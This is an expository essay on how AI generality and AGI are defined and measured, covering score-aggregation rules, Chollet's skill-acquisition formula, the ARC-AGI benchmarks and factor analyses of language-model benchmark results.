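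| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
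| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, so the table is out of date on what AI can do, but it is still a good example of how the method works.

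Hendrycks and colleagues' definition describes the tasks and gives examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the exact questions, but two graders can arrive at different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that readers will have to decide whose judgement seems reasonable.

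"A Definition of AGI" gives ten broad abilities equal weight to favour breadth, and acknowledges that other weightings could be reasonable. One odd result is that moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately is worth one point out of 100, while all of calculus is worth two. Few people would call that ratio right, but it isn't obvious what the ratio should be. Wages at least reflect what somebody was willing to pay for a task, whereas the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory identifies separate abilities without establishing how much each one matters.

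Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid using economic value as a measure, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The example shows that economic value isn't enough for generality, but it is a weaker objection to GDPval, which tests whether one system can do many kinds of work, not how much money it makes.

### A human map of machine abilities

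Factor analysis of human test scores describes how people differ from one another, and the abilities of machines may not group in the same way. For example, a child who could not store new memories would never learn to read. But GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories and gets full marks for reading and writing, because it acquired its knowledge during training and then stopped learning.

Machines can also use one ability to compensate for a weakness in another. A model can take in a very long text at once, so users often paste in whatever it needs to remember, such as a company's entire code. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", in which a large working memory hides the lack of long-term storage. Looking facts up in a search engine similarly hides unreliable recall. In their view, such workarounds are inefficient and fail on tasks that build up context over days or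 weeks. If they are right, a test of week-long tasks would reveal the weakness without any theory of human memory. If a model passed that test by rereading its notes every morning, a score of zero for long-term storage would mainly reflect that it isn't built like a person.

How a list divides abilities also affects the weights. CHC researchers have good reason to separate storing memories from retrieving them, but this gives long-term memory 20 points. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves out six sensory, motor and domain-specific domains from the wider CHC taxonomy. If all sixteen domains counted equally and GPT-5 got nothing on those six, its score would be 36 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues say they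 leave out bodily skills because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

Abilities can be divided in other ways. The 2026 paper reduces the ten domains to two, one for accumulated knowledge and one for solving new problems, and drops vision and hearing because they fit neither. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind make social cognition one of their ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over general knowledge, vision and reasoning.

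A taxonomy of human abilities seems right for judging whether a machine is human-level, since that claim compares the machine with people. It is a weaker guide to whether the machine is general, because it leaves out useful abilities that people lack.

### From many scores to one

People who agree on a list of domains can still disagree about how to combine the scores. For example, system A might score 95, 90 and 20 in three domains, while system B scores 70, 65 and 60. A has the higher ordinary average (68.3 to 65), but B has the higher geometric mean (64.9 to 55.5). The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and one low score lowers it more than it lowers the ordinary average.

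| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Average with weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 86.0 | 67.5 |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 48.5 | 62.5 |
| Geometric mean | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| Minimum | 20.0 | 60.0 |

System A wins on the plain average and scores extremely well when its best domain gets the most weight, but it loses under the other three rules in the table. With a pass mark of 80, it passes under only one of the five rules. System B scores between 60 and 67.5 under all five.

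System A has a jagged profile, with abilities far above the standard in some areas and far below it in others. Jaggedness matters here because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores. Changing the weights can move System A's average anywhere from 20 to 95, but System B's only from 60 to 70. GPT-5 has both full marks and a zero in the table of ten domains, so its overall score could be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the weights. It would score 97 per cent if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted.

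The weights don't affect which systems score 100, because as long as every domain has some weight, a system can average 100 only by scoring 100 in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word AGI for that score, so their definition requires 100 in every domain, and the average only affects how close a system appears to be. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) interprets the definition the same way and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail because their profiles are jagged. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies. Anyone who proposes a lower threshold, such as 90, has to defend a set of weights.

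Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because it lets great strength in one domain offset total failure in another. He uses a family of means that includes several of the rules above:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the *n* domains, and *p* determines how much high scores can make up for low ones. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more and would put system A at 42. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

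On this measure, GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 per cent and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. A system with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth would drop from 90 to about 38. The plain average can also hide failures within a domain. GPT-5's 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning combines perfect scores on deduction with a zero for adapting to unstated rules. A weighted geometric mean of the same subscores is 19 per cent.

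Fourati supports his measure by pointing to other benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, both closer to 24 than to 58, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a hard set of reasoning problems. This is weak evidence, because a score on one set of puzzles depends on how difficult its designers made them, and an easier benchmark would have matched the 58 just as well.

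Fourati's measure is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. A geometric mean is zero whenever any score is zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the geometric mean of 16 that he reports for GPT-5 depends on the number he chooses. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1 per cent, its overall result on his measure would rise from 24 to about 36, while its plain average would rise by a tenth of a point. Hardly any user would notice a memory that works one time in a hundred, and graders could easily disagree about whether it works at all.

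### A minimum in every domain

The argument for requiring a minimum score in each ability is that many tasks need several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90 per cent overall but can't store memories. It would have to relearn its job every morning, and getting better at mathematics would not help. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. Fourati adds that people with extremely uneven abilities usually have serious difficulties in daily life. A minimum also removes developers' incentive to raise a model's average by improving what it already does well.

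However, the rule gives strange results for people. A deaf physicist may score zero for auditory processing and so fail any test that requires a minimum in all ten domains, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. She can read instead of listening, and can still learn and reason about nearly anything. Some abilities are easier to do without than others, but a uniform minimum makes them all equally necessary. Her case also makes it harder to dismiss a model's performance merely because it works around a missing ability.

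A minimum also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list. Adding an eleventh domain can lower a system's minimum but never raise it, so a sceptic who keeps adding domains will eventually find one where the system fails. A badly designed test in a single domain can also decide the verdict. Progress outside the weakest domain doesn't change the minimum. GPT-5 can do far more than GPT-4, but the two rank equally by this standard because both score zero for memory storage.

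It therefore seems reasonable to require a minimum only for abilities that nothing else can replace, and to identify them by watching where systems fail on long, varied tasks. Memory across weeks of work could plausibly be one of them, unlike drawing circles with a mouse. Fourati thinks no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all the separate scores alongside the total. An employer who needs a translator and one who needs a bookkeeper can then each apply their own weights.

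## Does generality mean doing many things or learning new ones?

A list of tasks, however carefully weighted, measures what a system can do at the time of the test. Some researchers would rather measure how well it learns. Suppose one system performs 1,000 tasks well because its developers trained it on each one, but it can't learn anything else. A second system knows only ten tasks but can learn any other in an hour. The first is far more general if generality means breadth, or competence on many different tasks, but it isn't general at all if generality means adaptability, the ability to learn new tasks quickly from little experience.

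Suppose a firm needs 200 tasks done and the catalogue covers 190 of them. The firm can hand over those 190 immediately. The apprentice would need up to 200 hours of lessons, but afterwards it could do all 200 tasks and learn whatever else the firm needed the following year. Because software is easy to copy, one apprentice's lessons could serve thousands of customers. The catalogue is still the better choice for work that rarely changes, or where even an hour of beginner's mistakes would be unacceptable.

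### The case for breadth

Breadth is easy to observe because an examiner can set tasks and count successes without knowing how the developers trained the system. It is also close to what users want. A lawyer who needs a contract in Portuguese does not care whether the translator learned the language from a thousand pages or a billion. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues against judging intelligence by skill, but he accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do the task as specified.

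Some proposed tests of AGI count how many tasks a system can do. AGI Society mentions one by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, also treat generality as breadth. They describe AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, and generality. They divide generality into five levels, from agents that do a single task to agents that can handle the full range of human cognitive tasks. Learning is not one of their dimensions. By contrast, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, list learning and adaptation among five dimensions of agents and have no separate dimension for breadth.

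Such a scale helps a regulator who wants to know how many settings an agent might appear in. But it leaves open how to tell one kind of task from another. If all 1,000 tasks in the catalogue were card games, few people would place the agent near the top of the scale.

### Bought skill

When someone plays chess very well, people reasonably infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used some more general ability to learn it. Chollet points out that this inference fails for machines. Developers can build knowledge of the game into a program, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply enormous amounts of training data. Either way, the system gains skill without gaining any ability to handle something new.

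Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table for a video game. It stores a suitable action for each of a huge number of situations, and in an unfamiliar situation it returns the action stored for the most similar one. With enough entries the table will play well, but adding more never makes it better at generalising, because that depends only on the rule for finding similar situations. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked in much the same way. OpenAI Five, which played the game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beaten top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably. The system could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

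An advocate of breadth could reply that it doesn't matter how developers give a system its skills, as long as it has enough of them. This is a good reply when developers can anticipate what users will need. Chollet doubts that they can for a task like driving. He notes that even 30 million recorded situations were too few to teach a model to drive by imitation alone.

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the developers did not foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation extends to new tasks that share only abstract features with tasks the system has encountered before. He uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation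 over the tasks within human experience.

The tasks must also be new to the developers. Otherwise a programmer could solve an IQ puzzle herself, write the solution into a program and credit the program with her own intelligence.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. A simplified version of his formula is:

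Intelligence = average over all tasks in the scope of [ *w* × *θ* × *G* / (*P* + *E*) ].

Here *w* is the value the assessor places on the task, and *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving it. *G* is the generalisation difficulty, *P* is priors (relevant knowledge the system starts with) and *E* is experience. The full version also weights each course that training might take by its probability, so a system that only sometimes reaches the required skill gets less credit.

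Chollet measures *G*, *P* and *E* with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, which Legg and Hutter also used for their weights. If the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long and the system already contains 500 of those bits in some form, then *P* is 0.5. *E* is the sum of the relevant new information in each step of training. A slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times accumulates more experience than a fast learner that absorbs it the first time, because the repeats contain nothing new for the fast learner.

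*G* is the fraction of the real solution that is still missing, given the system's initial knowledge and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. (Chollet's wording describes *G* as the fraction that this program explains, but his equation gives the fraction left unexplained.) In one of his examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labeled "false" and that 0.15 is labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets this right. If the shortest rule had been good enough for the test, *G* would have been zero, and the task would have added nothing to the system's intelligence.

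Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task, with *G* equal to 0.4 for both and *w* and *θ* equal to 1. The first starts with half of the solution and the second with a tenth, and both then receive experience of 0.5. The first scores 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.4, and the second scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67. The second is more intelligent on this measure because it reached the same skill with less prior knowledge.

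The catalogue scores about zero on all its 1,000 tasks because it starts with the solutions and has nothing to generalise. A system that retains what it learns will also score low when retested on a task it has mastered, because its priors are now high and the task poses little difficulty. Chollet would accept this result because he regards skill as a product of intelligence. But it makes the formula unsuitable for choosing who should do work that depends on existing skill, such as surgery.

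No one can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests. He says that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He also calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective", so *w* raises the same question as the weights in a list of jobs or mental abilities.

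### Generality as evenness

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) defines generality by whether an agent succeeds on all tasks up to some level of difficulty, since any agent has limited resources. This definition does not depend on how many tasks the agent can do or how well it learns new ones. An agent whose success falls off sharply at that level is more general than one whose successes and failures are scattered across easy and hard tasks.

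For example, an examiner might sort 100 tasks into ten grades of difficulty, with ten tasks in each. One system passes every task in the five easiest grades and none in the harder grades. Another passes five tasks in each grade. Both pass 50 tasks, so they are equally capable overall, but the first is much more general because it passes everything up to grade five.

This separates "general" from "human-level". A system could be perfectly general at the level of a small child if it passed every easy task and no hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality don't always go together, so a very specialised agent may still be highly capable.

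The result depends on how one measures difficulty, as they acknowledge. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a computer. If difficulty means the proportion of people who fail, a computer that multiplies perfectly but misreads a simple drawing looks very uneven. If it means the number of computing steps, people look uneven. Evenness also doesn't show whether a system can learn, because the catalogue could be perfectly even across its 1,000 tasks.

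### Speed in place of generality

Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that people are general, would drop the word "general" and keep adaptability. In February 2026 they proposed a new goal for the field, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

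They sort existing definitions of AGI by whether a system must do tasks or learn them, and by whether those tasks include everything, everything important, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They argue that a definition based on doing commits researchers to an endless list of benchmarks, whereas one based on learning has an obvious metric. They also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They attribute AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures to its developers' focus on that task alone, and see no reason why the same system should also do laundry. An adaptable system could fit this view if each copy specialised in a different job.

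Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal has the advantage of rewarding fast learning directly, but the result depends on whether speed is measured in time or in examples. A developer with ten times as many computers may be able to train a model in a tenth of the time without making it any better at learning, but the model would still need the same number of examples. Goldfeder and colleagues also don't say how fast is fast enough.

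Measuring speed of learning doesn't remove the endless list of tasks either, because an examiner still has to choose which tasks to teach. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the non-human tasks to those with "utility", but leave others to define it. They reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, but their own definition requires a system to exceed humans at every human task, so anyone verifying that would need a human baseline for each one.

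### The ARC puzzles

The best-known attempt to test adaptability is Chollet's 2019 Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to extend a line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker has to work out the rule and gets three attempts to draw the answer for a new grid.

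The design follows his theory closely. Every puzzle is different, so practice on one should help little with another, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret. To compare people and machines fairly, he designed the puzzles to rely only on "Core Knowledge", which some developmental psychologists believe humans are born with. It includes the ideas that objects persist, agents have goals and small numbers can be added. His evidence on human performance was thin, showing only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle.

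Developers soon tried to engineer high scores on these puzzles too. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from each puzzle as it tries to solve it. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, then raised scores further.

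ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the originals. More than 400 untrained people took part in the calibration. The average score was 60 per cent, and at least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

The foundation now believes that training has compromised both versions. A developer can repeatedly have a model generate ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of these may cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model hardly needs to adapt during the test. As evidence, the foundation cites a Gemini 3 model whose reasoning matched numbers to colours as ARC does (3 is green, 6 is magenta), although the prompt contained only numbers and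 never mentioned ARC. This shows that the model was trained on ARC puzzles, but not how much they contributed to its score.

### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including an undo and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private for the organisers' own tests and 55 are private for competitions.

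The score depends on how many actions an AI agent takes to complete each level, so it comes closer to measuring learning than a simple pass mark would. If the human baseline for a level is 40 actions and the agent needs 80, it gets (40/80)², or 25 per cent. With 50 actions it would get 64 per cent, and with 400 only 1 per cent. An agent that tries everything therefore scores badly even if it eventually wins. The count includes only moves that change the game, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

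ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human baseline, which comes from 458 members of the public whom the foundation tested in San Francisco. They had a single attempt at each game and had not seen it before. The baseline for a level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took, but one lucky choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach. ARC Prize replaced it with the median number of actions and raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that an excellent result on one level could make up for a poor result on another. Together these changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

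ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each game. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one game, while two of 14 finished another. The median for each level includes only players who completed it, so the baseline doesn't represent everyone who tried.

When the benchmark came out, the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize argued at the time that such models' reasoning, unlike people's, was still tied to subjects they already knew. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra reached its scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the run where the model beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, it used about half as many actions as the baseline on average. (That run scored 98.6 per cent overall; the 99.9 comes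 from a run with a lower reasoning setting.) ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines began to win the games. Instead, it found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

Action efficiency is only one kind of efficiency. Chollet's 2019 paper also mentions computation, time, energy and risk, and the ranking can change depending on which kind is measured. People were still much cheaper than the 99.9 per cent run, which cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

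### Memory and the harness

Astra's two headline scores come from different harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's features to preserve that reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
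|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Even with no reasoning, Astra did far better than at maximum effort in the standard harness. So most of the gap probably comes from how well the system keeps track of what it has already found out.

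Whether this should count depends on what a harness contributes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses at launch because a harness built for particular games contains its designers' intelligence. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game that the harness's builders already knew, so in Chollet's terms they had supplied the priors. Nothing in ARC Prize's account suggests that OpenAI's adapter contains knowledge of the games, and any developer can use the same features. The adapter also seems to give the fairer comparison with the human testers, since people remember what they tried a minute ago without having to write it down. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

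The choice of harness matters even more when comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement. With a harness built by Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 per cent to completing every level.

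The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It warned from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it stood by this after Astra's result. The definition covers any skill, whereas the games have fixed rules, clear goals and sessions of about 20 minutes. A system could learn all of them faster than people do and still be slow to learn how to run a restaurant. Astra's result is strong evidence of adaptability within a narrow range of tasks. Critics may still think the foundation has raised its standard after the fact, particularly since ARC Prize had called its human data "the receipt" for the statement that AGI did not yet exist. The foundation is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

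### New to whom?

Testing adaptability still requires someone to choose the new tasks, so it doesn't end arguments about which tasks to include. A single studio made the games in ARC-AGI-3, avoiding language, numbers and cultural symbols, and revised or removed games that people found too hard. In terms of the five slots, the distribution *D* consists of grid games that at least two people in a small group could finish. Chollet defends this kind of selection because he thinks human tasks are the only ones researchers can meaningfully assess at present. A system that quickly learned tasks people are very bad at, such as navigating in four dimensions, would get no credit for it. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is best at everything, so even the apprentice's "any other task" has to mean any task of certain kinds.

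It is also hard to establish that a task is new. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the studio's practical test, which treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This keeps the games different from one another, but not necessarily from a model's training data. The public games show developers the format, and ARC Prize received nearly a million results on public games between first previewing the benchmark and publishing its human data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on large numbers of imitations, but outsiders can't rule it out without access to the training data, and the foundation suspects that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles.

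Counting actions measures *E*, the experience a model gains in the game, but leaves out *P*, the priors it brings to the game. A language model's initial training could count as experience, since it consists of data, or as priors, since the model has it before the game begins. Either way, it belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Its size is unknown because only relevant knowledge counts, and nobody knows how much a billion pages of text and code help with an unfamiliar grid game.

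Chollet's own 2019 rules would exclude this comparison. He wrote that researchers should not use a test like ARC for systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes, and Astra almost certainly has them. People don't fully meet the condition either, because an adult who grew up with video games has years of practice at working out what a button does. The action counts show only that Astra needed fewer moves than people did to master these games, given what each already knew.

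A better test would fix what a system has learned before the test begins. Chollet suggested training a system on one known game and then having an independent examiner write secret variants with different rules. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed on each variant. This would work well for a small model trained from scratch. For a model already trained on much of the internet, the examiner would have to guess which variants are new to it.

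## Do the test scores of AI systems point to one general ability?

Psychologists also use "general" to describe a single ability that affects performance on many mental tests, as distinct from how many tasks a person can do or how fast she learns. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed such an ability, general intelligence or *g*, to explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. It is now the general factor at the top of CHC theory. Several researchers have since looked for the same pattern in the scores of AI systems.

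### The general factor in people

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis summarises these correlations as a general factor, which accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance (the differences between people's scores). For example, if ten tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, the largest component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55 per cent, of the variance.

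The general factor, *g*, summarises how people's test scores differ. If everyone had the same scores, there would be no *g* to extract, however high those scores were. Nor does *g* indicate how able a group is. Researchers have found a general factor in dogs and orangutans, and Ilić and Gignac point out that it appears among people at every level of ability, whereas AI researchers usually reserve "general intelligence" for human-level performance. A group of quite weak AI systems could therefore show general intelligence in the psychologists' sense.

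Hardly anyone disputes the statistical pattern, but its cause is controversial. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* sets out the main explanations. One is that a common cause, such as faster or more efficient processing in the brain, improves performance on every test.

Another explanation for the correlations is that tests draw on overlapping processes. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes of equal importance and each test uses a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, as they do in people. But with ten tests, there probably won't be any process that all of them use. The general factor would still exist as a statistic, but it wouldn't correspond to any particular thing in the mind.

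A third explanation is that abilities reinforce one another as they develop, so abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated. For example, a child who reads well picks up more words, which makes her a better reader and helps her with word problems in mathematics.

### Factor analyses of language models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, many of them variants of GPT-3, on 27 language tasks. The average correlation between task scores was 0.56, but they concluded that the models' capabilities were "not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, next-word prediction and reasoning. The statistical fit was poor, as they expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples grouped the tasks in nearly the same way.

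Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public repository and removed near-copies until 591 were left. The average correlation between scores on 12 tests was 0.73, well above the human figure, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They used a bifactor model, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as splitting each score into a general part, a part specific to a group of tests, and noise. They had planned to use a structure with four abilities under a general factor, but it gave impossible results, and simpler structures fitted badly.

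The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Burnell and colleagues' three factors also correlate with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, much as the broad abilities beneath *g* do in people. The choice of tests also matters. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 scores came from the same battery of multiple-choice questions, and none tested spatial ability. Because of this narrow selection, and because a model may score well on material its training covered, Ilić and Gignac left open whether they had found general intelligence or general achievement. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test collections that are too narrow, and notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble a broad enough set for people.

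Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used by far the largest sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined ten widely used benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) examined only creative tasks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor's share of variance |
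|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 language tasks | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of reasoning puzzles | 72% of the variance the factors explain |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 standard benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 82% |
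| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 standard benchmarks | 90% |

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79 per cent for a recent set of leading models. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the methods differ and a small set of similar tests tends to give a higher share. The "Neuropsychologically Grounded" paper presents its 75 per cent partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing.

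*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released from September 2024 onwards. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four. When the paper instead adds models to the sample one by one, the share never drops below 90 per cent.

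The paper also finds that after the general factor is removed, most of the correlations between five benchmarks are negative, averaging −0.24, and interprets this as hidden specialisation. However, all five tests contribute about equally to that factor, so the scores left after removing it must nearly cancel out, and their average correlation would be close to −0.25 with or without specialisation. Which tests are still positively correlated is more informative. Hard mathematics and hard science questions are one example.

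A general factor can explain a high percentage of the variation in scores even if every model does well on some tests and badly on others, provided they all have the same gaps. For example, if every model scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, that test would drop out of the analysis because there would be no differences to explain.

### An index with one dimension

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the best-known measure based on a single dimension, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI says the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability". Benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so no single one can track progress for long.

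Each model gets one number, *C*, and a curve links it to the score one would expect on each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*))).

Here *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the steepness of its curve. If *d* is 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent and one at 160 should score 88 per cent. On a steep curve, a small rise in the index makes a large difference to the benchmark score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at about 139 on the index and 8 per cent on a set of FrontierMath problems, and GPT-5 mini at about 142 on the index and 19 per cent on the problems.

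The index connects benchmarks through models that have taken more than one of them. If model A takes tests 1 and 2 and model B takes tests 2 and 3, the index can use their results on test 2 to put all three tests on one scale. This works only if the tests measure roughly the same thing. If test 2 is about mathematics and test 3 about coding, and B is good at mathematics but poor at coding, test 3 will look harder than it is.

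The ECI assumes a single dimension, so two models with the same ECI should get the same score on every benchmark, and a model with a higher ECI should do better on all of them. Epoch AI justifies this assumption by the agreement between benchmarks. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, and the correlation was nearly as high between different subjects (0.68) as within one subject (0.79). Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, where a single number may hide differences that users care about.

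Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for dimensions of ability beyond a general one. The largest component in its data accounts for about half the variance, and all the main benchmarks contribute to it positively. A second component, barely distinguishable from chance, separates models that are good at multi-step computer tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the data look simpler than they are.

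### Compute as a common cause

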